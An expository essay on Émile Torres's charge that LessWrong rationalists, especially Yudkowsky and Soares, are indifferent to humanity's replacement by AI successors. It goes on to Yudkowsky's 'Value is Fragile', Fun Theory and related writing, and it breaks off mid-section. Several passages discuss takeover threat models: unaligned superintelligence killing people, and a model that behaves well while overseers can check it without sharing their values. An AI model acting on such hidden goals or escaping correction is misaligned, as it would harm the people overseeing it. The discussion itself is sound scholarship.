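# LessWrong rationalists on human values and indifferent AI successors

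## What does Torres accuse the rationalists of, and on what evidence?

LessWrong is an online forum that opened in 2009 for discussing how people can reason and decide better. Its members are known as rationalists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer and AI researcher who started it, had earlier co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit originally called the Singularity Institute. Nate Soares is now MIRI's president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller, which concludes that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

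The "it" is artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. An ASI is unaligned if its makers, or people in general, would not endorse its goals. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like present methods, "would be a death sentence". His basic reason is that engineers grow these systems, much like organisms, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. An unaligned ASI would not need to hate people to kill them, because it would have other uses for the matter they are made of.

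Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies threats to humanity's survival, thinks this only looks like a plea to save the human race. Torres once belonged to a related school, longtermism, which holds that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They left convinced that it does serious harm, and have since become one of the best-known critics of longtermism, rationalism and the movements around them.

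### Two meanings of "humanity", two kinds of extinction

Torres's charge depends on what a writer means by "humanity". The word can refer narrowly to our species, Homo sapiens, or broadly enough to include posthumans, beings who descend from humans or are made by them and who differ radically from us. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a paper for the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, Torres (2025) finds the broad sense in the work of several philosophers. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants, even non-biological ones, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Torres points out that, under Bostrom's definition, "humanity" would survive even if an artificial superintelligence killed every person on Earth, because the superintelligence would itself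 be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

Similarly, "extinction" has two senses. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, Torres (2025) uses "terminal extinction" for the end of our species, whatever comes after it, and "final extinction" for the end of our species with no successors left behind. If everyone died next year and nothing took our place, that would be final extinction, but it would be only terminal extinction if we created posthumans before dying out.

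Anyone who uses "humanity" broadly will count only final extinction as human extinction, because if Homo sapiens dies out but leaves successors, humanity continues through them. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even though one wants Homo sapiens to last and the other is working to replace it.

### The charge

Torres made this accusation twice in 2025. The Tech Policy Press essay, published in July, directs it at many Silicon Valley figures, including Yudkowsky. A few months later, Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares by name in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of the book for Truthdig. Together, the two pieces make four claims.

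One of Torres's accusations is indifference. Torres writes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, in which humanity disappears without leaving successors. In Torres's account, our species matters to them because it has to survive long enough to produce those successors, and they would see its disappearance after that as no great loss.

Torres also makes the stronger claim that the rationalists want the replacement to happen, and calls the project "digital eugenics". Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups within the species to dominate others. Digital eugenicists, on Torres's account, want a new, non-biological kind of being to replace the species altogether, either through uploading human minds to computers or through building AIs that are separate from us from the start. According to Torres's Truthdig review, an ASI that nobody controls will kill us, and an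 ASI that its makers do control will bring about a posthuman utopia in which Homo sapiens ends up "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and ultimately eliminated". Yudkowsky and Soares think everything depends on which of these we build, but Torres argues that it makes no difference for Homo sapiens.

That conclusion requires a reason why humans would disappear once posthumans exist, since the two could in principle live side by side. Torres's brief explanation is that after ASI arrives, humans would only use up resources that their successors could spend on grander things. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes in the July essay, openly argues that because resources are finite, we should engineer our own extinction. Torres has to infer from Yudkowsky's remarks in conversation that he and Soares take the same step.

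Torres also says that Yudkowsky would sacrifice all of humanity to bring about the posthuman future, and bases this on a single remark Yudkowsky made to an interviewer.

Finally, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealment, calling their book "propaganda" that hides their real worldview from the reader. Torres says the title really means that everyone will die if anyone builds ASI in the near future. As evidence, Torres contrasts the book's statement that humanity could still decide not to build ASI with a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report, in which the institute says it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems. Torres also says the two exploit the broad sense of "humanity", but the evidence for this is thinner. Torres quotes no passage in which Yudkowsky or Soares define the word that way, and the definitions in the bioethics paper come from Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill.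 The closest evidence in the review is a line from the book that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which leaves room for a replacement that is not bleak.

Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable ASI would probably annihilate everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. Unlike them, Torres sees no reason to think ASI can be controlled, and cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who likens a guarantee of safety for software that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop until people know how to build ASI safely.

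### What "pro-extinctionist" means

In the Tech Policy Press essay, Torres describes all these views as "overtly pro-extinctionist". The bioethics paper defines this label more exactly. Without that definition, a reader could easily think it means that the people who hold these views want everyone dead.

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. They then imagine a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Nearly everyone agrees that things get worse until the last death, but they disagree about what happens after it. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only insofar as dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short, so there is nothing further to regret once no one is left. On a "further-loss view", things become much worse, because the world has also lost all the happiness, art and knowledge that would have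 come later. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held this view, and thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists hold that the situation improves after the last death, because they think a world without us is better than a world with us.

None of that implies a wish to kill. Torres notes that most pro-extinctionists think it would be very wrong to cause extinction by violence. David Benatar, perhaps the most prominent of them, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

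How Torres classifies the rationalists depends partly on what "humanity" means. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to turn humans into something better, normally hold a further-loss view, because extinction would cost us the posthuman future. But if "humanity" means only Homo sapiens, a transhumanist who thinks a world of posthumans without Homo sapiens is better than one in which our species carries on counts as a pro-extinctionist. Torres writes in the paper that one "might wish" to classify some versions of these ideologies this way, but drops that caution in the Tech Policy Press essay.

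Torres is, "with some qualifications", an equivalence theorist. In one of the paper's scenarios, an ASI uses honest, good arguments to persuade everybody to have no children, and the species dies out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection. Torres denies being a pro-extinctionist but admits to some sympathy with the pro-extinctionist arguments and with a further-loss view that Torres calls humanism.

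This makes the charge harder to define than it looks. On an equivalence view, the absence of Homo sapiens is not bad in itself. If people freely and painlessly gave way to posthumans, Torres would need another reason to object, such as coercion, or the suffering and early deaths that the change might cause in practice. Yet in the Truthdig review Torres asks readers to value our species "as an end in itself", which sounds much more like humanism. The qualifications may reconcile these positions, but Torres does not explain in the review how they would.

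### Three remarks by Yudkowsky

The evidence about what Yudkowsky really wants comes largely from three things he said aloud in interviews and conversations.

Yudkowsky made one of these remarks to the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in a discussion that lasted more than four hours. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released it on 11 November 2024 as *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. According to Torres, Yudkowsky told Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, and said, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." The wording comes from Torres, who doesn't report what Wolfram had asked or what came next. The remark may come from a section of about three minutes that the episode's table of contents lists as "Existential Risk and Species Succession", starting about twenty minutes in.

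This is fairly strong evidence of indifference, because Yudkowsky complains about the quality of the replacement and seems to have no objection to replacement itself. It does not show that he wants a replacement. Much also depends on the meaning of "better", because he has argued since his essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) that a future shaped without human values would contain almost nothing of worth.

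Yudkowsky made the remark about sacrifice in a January 2025 interview with Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hopes that humanity will build a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future. The episode, The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, is part of a series on governing artificial general intelligence. The wording again comes from Torres, who again leaves out the question Yudkowsky was answering. In the quotation, he imagines that "sacrificing all of humanity" is the only way, and a reliable one, to bring godlike superintelligences into the world. These beings would "still care about each other", be aware of the world and have fun. In that case, he says, "I would ultimately make that trade-off."

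Yudkowsky also said that this is not "the trade-off we are faced with". Torres reports this in the Truthdig review, but then writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade if it were on offer, where Yudkowsky had said "ultimately". Torres's Tech Policy Press essay leaves out Yudkowsky's statement that we don't face this trade-off. It introduces the quotation with "similarly", directly after a passage on Google co-founder Larry Page, who expects that if we set digital minds free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". Yudkowsky has spent much of his career arguing the opposite.

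Yudkowsky's remark is poor evidence of a plan, because he denies that the conditions hold. It is much better evidence that he values the existence of such minds above the survival of everyone now alive. He ranked them that way when asked to choose, and adding that the choice is imaginary does not retract the ranking. If "sacrificing" means killing, he was even willing to contemplate something that most pro-extinctionists, as Torres describes them, would refuse.

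Torres says only that the remark about the park comes from "yet another conversation". It comes from the end of a session with listeners of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* contains the whole exchange. A joke about supporters of Bing, Microsoft's chatbot, suggests a date in early 2023, well before the book.

The host Ryan Sean Adams wanted to end with a little hope. He asked Yudkowsky to suppose that in 100 years humanity is still alive and functioning, in coexistence with a superintelligence, and to explain how that happened. Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence", which he took as an analogy with humans and cows. He predicted that in such a world someone had solved alignment, and that if any humans were alive, the superintelligences were "being quite nice to them". Torres's quotation begins just after this.

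Yudkowsky then wondered whether it is ethical for humans to have human children if they could have transhuman ones. He thought an existing person might reasonably choose eternal youth and decline the brain upgrades, but that deliberately having an unenhanced child would be like having "a very crippled child" when one could as easily have a healthy one. He asked whether humans as they are now are "kind of too sad". He said that in the happy future there would be "beings of light having lots of fun", living in a computing fabric powered by the Sun. Perhaps, he added, there is "enough real sentiment in people" that you clear all the humans off the Earth and leave it as a park. He concluded that this was always the point for everyone who had been involved for a long time.

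Torres cuts three important parts of Yudkowsky's remarks and marks only the first two cuts with ellipses. After asking whether humans are too sad, Yudkowsky laughed and said that he had friends who disagreed with him "so much about this point". After the line about the park, he added that one might maintain the Sun so that the Earth stayed a park beyond the Sun's natural life. And after saying "everyone", he corrected himself to "Maybe not literally everyone", but "the whole old crew". This correction counts against Torres's claim that everyone in the AI safety camp has always been fighting for this future. Later in the review, Torres repeats the line about the park but also drops its opening words about sentiment, so a guess at what people might want reads as a proposal.

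Yudkowsky never says where the humans go. He has just put the happy future inside a computing fabric and predicted kind treatment for any humans who survive, so it is more natural to read him as moving them than as killing them. But the passage is still not harmless with the missing sentences restored. Of the three remarks, the one about children, which Torres quotes almost in full, most supports the claim that Yudkowsky would like to see our species replaced. If it is wrong to have human children once better ones are possible, and people act on that, Homo sapiens ends within a few generations of the technology's arrival or, if people have stopped aging, once the last of them is gone. If nobody forces the parents, this is also close to the kind of extinction that an equivalence theorist does not object to.

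### Replies and objections

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who would welcome replacement by machines, citing Page and the AI researcher Richard Sutton as examples. They do not address Torres. They say that humanity should build ASI "someday", and that they care about minds of every kind, including ones with nothing like a human body. But they write that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and that killing everyone who stands in the way of your vision of the future is "supervillain behavior".

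The key phrase, "in its own right", means that the deaths of people now alive would be terrible whatever came afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a cheerful readiness to sacrifice them. It is weaker evidence against the claim of indifference, because Torres can reply that a person may be horrified by mass killing and still not mind if Homo sapiens slowly dies out with successors in place.

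Ozy Brennan raises a different objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for the magazine Asterisk. TESCREAL is an acronym that Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Republicans and Democrats would likewise look much alike to a medieval peasant.

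Brennan objects that Torres treats the shared premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks that Torres reads too much into thought experiments. Moral philosophers often argue about repugnant hypothetical choices, and Torres has found little evidence that anyone in these movements has acted on the ones in question. Brennan does not discuss the Faggella remark, but it is plainly a hypothetical of this kind. Brennan concedes, though, that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of the conclusions of ethical philosophy, and that this is dangerous.

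The complaint that Torres lumps people together applies most strongly to the Tech Policy Press essay, which links Yudkowsky to Page with a single "similarly". It applies less to the Truthdig review, where Torres mostly quotes Yudkowsky to show what Yudkowsky thinks. But Torres still attributes the resulting worldview to both of the book's authors, although Soares made none of the three remarks.

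## Why does "Value is Fragile" say that a future without human values would be worthless?

"Value is Fragile" is largely Yudkowsky's reply to views he held as a teenager and in his early twenties, which were nearly the opposite of those he became known for. Back then, he wanted superhuman intelligence to arrive as soon as possible, and he expected it to work out for itself which goals were right.

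### The view he gave up

In *Sites*, a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (1996) offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Singularity is the point at which technology produces minds smarter than ours. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

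Yudkowsky's reasons are clearest in an earlier essay, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he held that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He thought a mind that kept rewriting itself would drop any goal it had only because someone put it there, and keep the goals it could justify. He gave an 85% chance that this becomes certain beyond some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. He expected such a mind to drop human tastes too, and mocked people who thought their future selves would still enjoy chocolate. He also warned that giving a superintelligence goals chosen by humans was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried".

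He said he had no idea what goals a superintelligence would end up with, and that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

The closest Yudkowsky came to saying that people should support such an AI anyway is a passage in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000, revised April 2001). He imagines knowing that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included. This "Shiva-Singularity", he writes, "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to create something better is less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He ranks it far below the outcome he hoped for, in which every human being goes on growing forever, and he wanted his four grandparents to live to see that. But he refused to hope for any such paradise that "contravenes the ultimate good", so he was prepared to give up human survival if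 morality turned out to require it.

Yudkowsky described how he gave up this view in a series of posts in 2008. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he had argued in 1997 that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will find it and act on it, and if life has none, nothing we do matters, so we can ignore that case. In 2000 he noticed that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, whose money had started the institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for a project Atkins might regret. He began to think about what morality one could program into an AI as a fallback. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design a benevolent AI, whereas he had earlier expected intelligence alone to make an AI benevolent.

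He gave up the old view a year or two later, when he arrived at the idea of an "optimization process". *My Naturalistic Awakening* defines this as anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible, as human intelligence and natural selection both do. He came to see the idea as general when he invented a third example for a science fiction story, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without a mind. People easily imagine a mind having second thoughts about its goals, but it is much harder to see why a process that merely steers towards an outcome would evaluate whether that outcome was good.

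Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 AI design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species" and turn everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He doesn't explain why in that post. Presumably an AI waiting to learn the meaning of life would stock up on whatever might be useful once it knew, and since it would never find out, it would never stop.

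These posts are recollections, and Yudkowsky admits that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who were there had already corrected him once. The older essays support his main point, but he was less confident in them than his later caricature of himself suggests. By 2001 he was writing that it was only "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical.

### The argument of 2009

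Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* in January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before LessWrong opened. The essay argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. He says that the full case relies on about three quarters of what he had posted there, so the essay is more an outline of the argument than a proof.

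Yudkowsky begins with an objector who calls him a bigot and asks why a galaxy full of minds nothing like ours shouldn't find value in goals of their own. He answers that he would be delighted. He welcomes "strange beings who look nothing like me even in their own imaginations", with pleasures he couldn't begin to empathise with and life stories he could never understand. He says this is what the future looks like if things go *right*. He wants the future to inherit human values, and a being with no human body or ancestry could have them. The argument doesn't require Homo sapiens to continue, which matters for Torres's claim of indifference.

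He denies that such a future comes about by default. His argument distinguishes instrumental values, which a mind holds because they help it get something else, from terminal values, which it holds for their own sake. Nearly any mind will want energy and accurate beliefs as means to its goals, but its intelligence doesn't determine what those goals are. His stock example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that always chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips. Critics ask whether such a clever mind would notice that its goal was stupid and change it. Yudkowsky answers that it would have to judge the goal by the only standard it has, which is the number of paperclips.

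Yudkowsky thinks a successful mind need not end up with values like ours, even though ours evolved for good reasons. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring, but the animals it produced mostly don't try to maximise offspring. They want things that used to lead to offspring, and they want them unconditionally. An ancestor who sought out new things may have found more food, and we inherited the desire for novelty without the calculation of when it is useful. A mind with a different origin could make that calculation without ever wanting novelty for its own sake.

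Yudkowsky then considers minds that have every human value except one. A mind without boredom may replay a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. A mind without the idea that feelings should be *about* something will enjoy the sensation of making a discovery, finding a perfect lover or helping a friend when none of these things has happened. A mind that doesn't value conscious experience may make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. He claims that more than one such omission, though not every one, would make the future worthless.

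The last step answers the objection that we don't want to freeze the morals of 2009 forever, and that other minds could improve on them. Yudkowsky replies that a change counts as an improvement only by some criterion, and that this criterion is physically present "in our brains, and our brains alone". Even the wish to embrace alien minds is one that some humans have and a paperclip maximiser doesn't. If nothing with such wishes has any control over the future, nothing will fulfil them.

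The claim that this criterion exists in "our brains alone" is too strong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that other creatures, such as dolphins, bonobos or the nearest aliens, may care about a few of the same things. The argument still works if the criterion exists in only a few places, and certainly not in every mind that is good at planning.

A deeper disagreement is over the word "worthless". Yudkowsky means worthless by human standards, because he no longer believes there is a standard every mind must accept. Someone who still holds his 1998 view, that a clever enough mind discovers moral truths and acts on them, will reject the argument at this point. To defend that view, they would have to show both that moral truths exist and that a paperclip maximiser would care about them once it learned them.

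This also changes how to read his remark to Faggella about sacrificing humanity. In 2000 he would have let the superintelligence decide what counted as better than us, but by 2025 he was setting the conditions himself, and they were ones a human would set, such as having fun.

### A mind that never gets bored

Boredom is the most surprising of the three examples, because it seems like a minor human weakness and a mind without it sounds, if anything, more capable. In 1998 Yudkowsky remarked that "Superintelligences don't get bored", as a point about efficiency. By 2002, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, he was worrying about how a mind could live for a million years without running out of fun, becoming mechanical or "blissing out".

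"Value is Fragile" (2009) says that most possible minds would explore only as much as is efficient, then spend most of their time "exploiting the best alternative found so far". AI researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A calculation with invented numbers shows how heavily it can favor exploitation.

Suppose a mind will live for 1,000,000 periods and wants its experiences to have the highest total value. In each period it can try a new experience, whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, or repeat any earlier one for the same value as before. When should it stop trying new things?

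Suppose the mind's best experience so far falls short of a perfect 1 by a small gap *d*, and *n* periods remain. Trying something new loses about half a point, because a random experience averages 0.5 and the mind passes up one worth nearly 1. The new experience beats the old one with probability *d*, by *d*/2 on average, and the mind can enjoy that improvement in every remaining period. The expected gain is therefore about *n* × *d*²/2. This equals the loss when *d*² = 1/*n*, so with a million periods left, *d* is about 0.001.

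So the best policy is to explore until something scores above about 0.999. One experience in a thousand is that good, so the search takes about 1,000 tries on average. The mind then repeats that experience for the remaining 99.9% of its life. By its own measure it does very well, scoring about 999,000 points, while a mind that never repeated anything would score about 500,000. A longer life makes the imbalance worse. Given 100 million periods, the mind would explore for about 10,000 and spend the other 99.99% on repeats.

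Unlike this mind, humans tire of repetition. If the mind valued each repeat noticeably less than the last, settling on a single experience would no longer be its best policy, even if nothing else about it changed.

The example makes assumptions that favor its conclusion. Its world never changes, one try reveals exactly what an experience is worth, and no discovery leads to others. A mind with rivals, or one in a changing world, would explore for longer. But it would do so only while exploring was useful to it, and Yudkowsky is worried about what it does afterwards.

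One can also deny that the result is worthless. If the mind repeats a blissful experience, a hedonist may think the future has gone very well, and some of Carlsmith's friends would agree.

### How small an error is fatal?

Yudkowsky's three cases each remove an entire dimension of value. Carlsmith notes a point by Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. The cases don't show that *any* small error would ruin the future, although Yudkowsky sometimes suggests something close to that. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that as you begin to mutate it, the value of what the AI creates "falls off rapidly".

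Fragility means sensitivity to error, so the claim that value is fragile is incomplete without specifying the kind of error and what the mind with that error can do. Some errors do little harm however powerful the mind is. Suppose an AI scores every possible future within a small amount, *e*, of our own score, and brings about the future it scores highest. We might score that future *e* lower than the AI does and our own favourite *e* higher, so we lose at most 2*e*.

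Errors are dangerous when they are small in familiar cases and huge elsewhere. The mind without boredom has this kind of error. Someone who watched its first 500 periods would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it settle on a favourite, and might conclude that it loved novelty as much as we do.

Carlsmith thinks the best formal support for Yudkowsky's claim is "extremal Goodhart", named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree closely about the options an ordinary agent considers. But a vastly more powerful agent searches many more options, and the two sets can disagree about those. The best option by one set may then be no better than a random pick by the other, and by most human values a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing. Carlsmith adds that this isn't a conclusive argument for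 getting an AI's values exactly right, because someone would still have to explain when and why the two sets stop agreeing.

The argument also depends on a picture of the future that the 2009 essay doesn't defend. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as assuming that, unless civilisation collapses or people coordinate very actively, something will "foom" (improve itself explosively) and then push the whole reachable universe hard in its favoured direction. If AIs gain influence slowly and people can keep correcting them, a flaw in their values matters much less. The outcome then depends on whether people correct the flaws faster than the AIs gain control. Having many AIs instead of one may also help, but they could still divide up the universe and each ruin its own share.

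None of this refutes the essay's central claim that a future is good only if something steers it towards what we value. But the conclusion that one mistake would lose us everything also depends on a forecast about technology, namely that there will be a very powerful optimiser that nobody can correct.

### Are other humans safe?

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument proves too much. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, then differences between humans should be fatal too, not only those between humans and AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse endless repeats of the best experience, or bliss inside an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky offers as examples of ruined futures. If they would still endorse these futures after careful reflection, they are "effectively, paperclippers relative to him".

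The same problem can arise between humans. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure may have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then see the other's universe as a waste. Ordinary selfishness also causes trouble, since Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves. Carlsmith takes this logic to an absurd conclusion, in which you can trust only your present self with the future, because even reading a book might change your values by tomorrow.

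Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this. People usually avoid this conclusion by assuming that human values would converge if people thought long enough. That assumption also matters for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should do. Carlsmith calls such convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips if they were put in charge.

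If he is right about that, values can differ somewhat from ours and still lead to good futures, even under a powerful optimiser. Yudkowsky can reasonably say that a paperclip maximiser's values are too different from ours, but he needs a further argument to say the same of an AI that has learned from us.

### Do language models inherit human values?

In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that our values "will not appear from nowhere" in a machine. Today's language models, however, are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of boredom, friendship and discovery, and engineers then train them further to be helpful and kind. The models therefore appear to inherit a fairly detailed version of human morals, but whether that inheritance is reliable is disputed.

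Carlsmith asks why things should go wrong with AIs that people have trained to be nice in familiar human settings. In one of the two answers he quotes, Soares expects the first such minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate part that contains the goal. Their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions, and small details could lead that process to almost any outcome. On this view, a model may pick up many human-like tendencies and still discard them once it can reflect on them.

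Yudkowsky argues that training corrects beliefs much better than it corrects goals. When a mind has a false belief, its predictions fail, and "reality hits back". A wrong goal gets no such correction if it produces the right behaviour in every case that the trainers check. A model could therefore learn exactly what people value without coming to value it. Similarly, humans know that natural selection shaped them to have offspring, but they use contraception anyway.

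This is a good reason to think that inheritance could fail, but it doesn't show that it will. Carlsmith makes a strong reply when he asks which part of the argument doesn't apply to people. We also have conflicting impulses that we sort out as we go, and reality doesn't correct our ultimate goals either. If human reflection still tends to reach decent values, that is probably because of its starting point. A language model starts much closer to us than a paperclip maximiser does, though it has no body, no childhood and a very different kind of brain.

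The good behaviour of present models is some evidence that they start close enough to our values, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from situations where people can still check and correct the models, and there a model that shares our values may act the same as one that only resembles us.

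## What future do Fun Theory and MIRI ask for, and are present humans in it?

Near the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says that instead of a universe of paperclips, he wants one with sentient beings who learn, discover and choose freely, and who don't have the same experience over and over. For details, he refers readers to Fun Theory, a series of posts from December 2008 and January 2009 in which he tried to describe a future people would want to live in.

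He thought most inventors of utopias fail at this. In *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary of the series for novelists and futurists, he suggests picturing a typical day in utopia, long after the excitement of the good news has worn off. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again, but two months later he might not be having much fun. Yudkowsky would therefore remove drudgery and leave people with hard problems. They should do things with their own brains and bodies instead of pressing buttons, and what they do should have lasting consequences. He also expects a good future to shock us, just as parts of our time would horrify Benjamin Franklin.

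*Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by the LessWrong users PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, condenses a slightly later post in which Yudkowsky explains what drives him. According to the summary, his motivation "isn't even specifically about preserving human values", but simply about a future much better than the present. Such a future might not include Homo sapiens, so whether present humans are part of it depends largely on how he expects people to reach it.

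### Growing up slowly

Yudkowsky wants people to become smarter as they live, because a smarter mind can take on challenges that it couldn't understand before. He wants this to happen gradually, so that they can absorb each increase before the next.

Part of his reason is practical. In PeerInfinity and colleagues' summary of "Growing Up is Hard", he points out that each part of the brain works properly only if the other parts behave as expected, so changing one may disrupt the others. He is even more wary of adding new emotions, which he would do slowly and conservatively even with a superintelligence's help.

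The pace of change also affects whether present people survive it. Yudkowsky thought that making someone a hundred times smarter in a single step would amount to erasing them and replacing them with someone else. If the same change takes centuries, the original person may live through it.

That person would not stay recognisably human, though. In another post, "Continuous Improvement", Yudkowsky asks how long a life can keep getting better. He concludes that if a mind needs exponentially more resources to keep improving, even a whole galaxy will last only some thousands of years. Someone who starts with one kilogram of matter and needs 1% more each year would use up our galaxy's roughly 10⁴² kilograms in about 9,700 years (1.01⁹⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴²), and would have stopped being Homo sapiens long before then.

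If everyone grew in this way, the result would be what Torres calls terminal extinction, even if nobody died. Yudkowsky doesn't rule this out. None of his 31 laws requires that some people stay as they are, and in the one about intelligence he assumes that people in general get smarter.

### Minds that would overshadow us

Yudkowsky's most direct discussion of superior beings is *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), a post about the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. People in the Culture are healthy and rich and live for about four hundred years, while huge artificial intelligences called Minds run their ships and cities. Yudkowsky objects mainly to the presence of the Minds, because they could do any useful human work better "in a flash". He compares the humans to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who help to fight a war that the lion Aslan could win without them.

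He asks readers to imagine they already have health, long life and the promise of further growth, and then asks whether they would also want someone to create new superintelligences near them. He suspects they might prefer to remain "the main characters", at least for now. In the future he favours, existing people grow into Minds themselves and eventually decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. The new people they create might be Minds from the start, or might have different emotions that let them live untroubled beside greater minds.

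An imaginary critic in the post accuses Yudkowsky of caring far too much about the six billion "squishy things" now alive. He replies that he wants to start the future as he means it to continue, "with concern for the living", and that stepping on six billion faces would be a bad beginning. Yudkowsky had taken the opposite side ten years earlier, in 1998, when he wrote, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou quotes this line in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Arc.

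But his concern is for people who are already alive, and it doesn't extend to keeping their species going. Once they have grown up, they may fill the galaxy with beings quite unlike us.

It is also unclear how the plan would protect people from one another. A commenter on the post objected that out of six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately, and will then overshadow the others just as an AI would. To prevent this, someone would have to hold back the people who want to grow fastest, which is hard to reconcile with letting everyone choose how to grow.

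### Why the AI should not be a person

When he wrote *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence to help bring this future about, but he wanted it to be nonsentient, with no subjective experience. He worried that an AI might model people in such detail that the models were themselves people, trapped inside it. He thought programmers would need a way to identify computations that are definitely not people, and that they would avoid many ethical problems if the AI itself weren't a person either.

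Yudkowsky gives his strongest reason in *Can't Unbirth a Child* (2008). Suppose someone creates a sentient AI, which then creates trillions more. They are peaceful, support themselves, and care about one another, but they also care deeply about making giant cheesecakes. Then they ask for the vote. If we refuse, we are imposing apartheid on people whose claim to the vote is as good as ours. If we agree, the galaxy may end up as "0.1% eudaimonia and 99.9% cheesecake", where eudaimonia means flourishing. He advises us never to get into this position, because people can make a nonsentient AI sentient later but can't take back a person they have created.

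He adds that a single sentient superintelligence might matter more morally than all of present humanity, which someone who valued Homo sapiens above everything else would not say. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) had called a new intelligent species "a child of humankind" and a new descendant of the family that began with Homo sapiens. This is close to the broad sense of "humanity" that Torres attributes to him, but he treats the kinship as a reason for caution. Such beings could have enormous claims on us, so he thinks we shouldn't create them until we, or something wiser than us, understand what we are doing.

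He doesn't say whether a friendly, nonsentient AI should eventually make itself sentient or start creating Minds.

### Whose wishes would the AI follow?

Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to settle such questions without leaving them to the programmers. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he described CEV as the objective that a friendly AI should pursue. He later explained the procedure more plainly in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website he helped to found.

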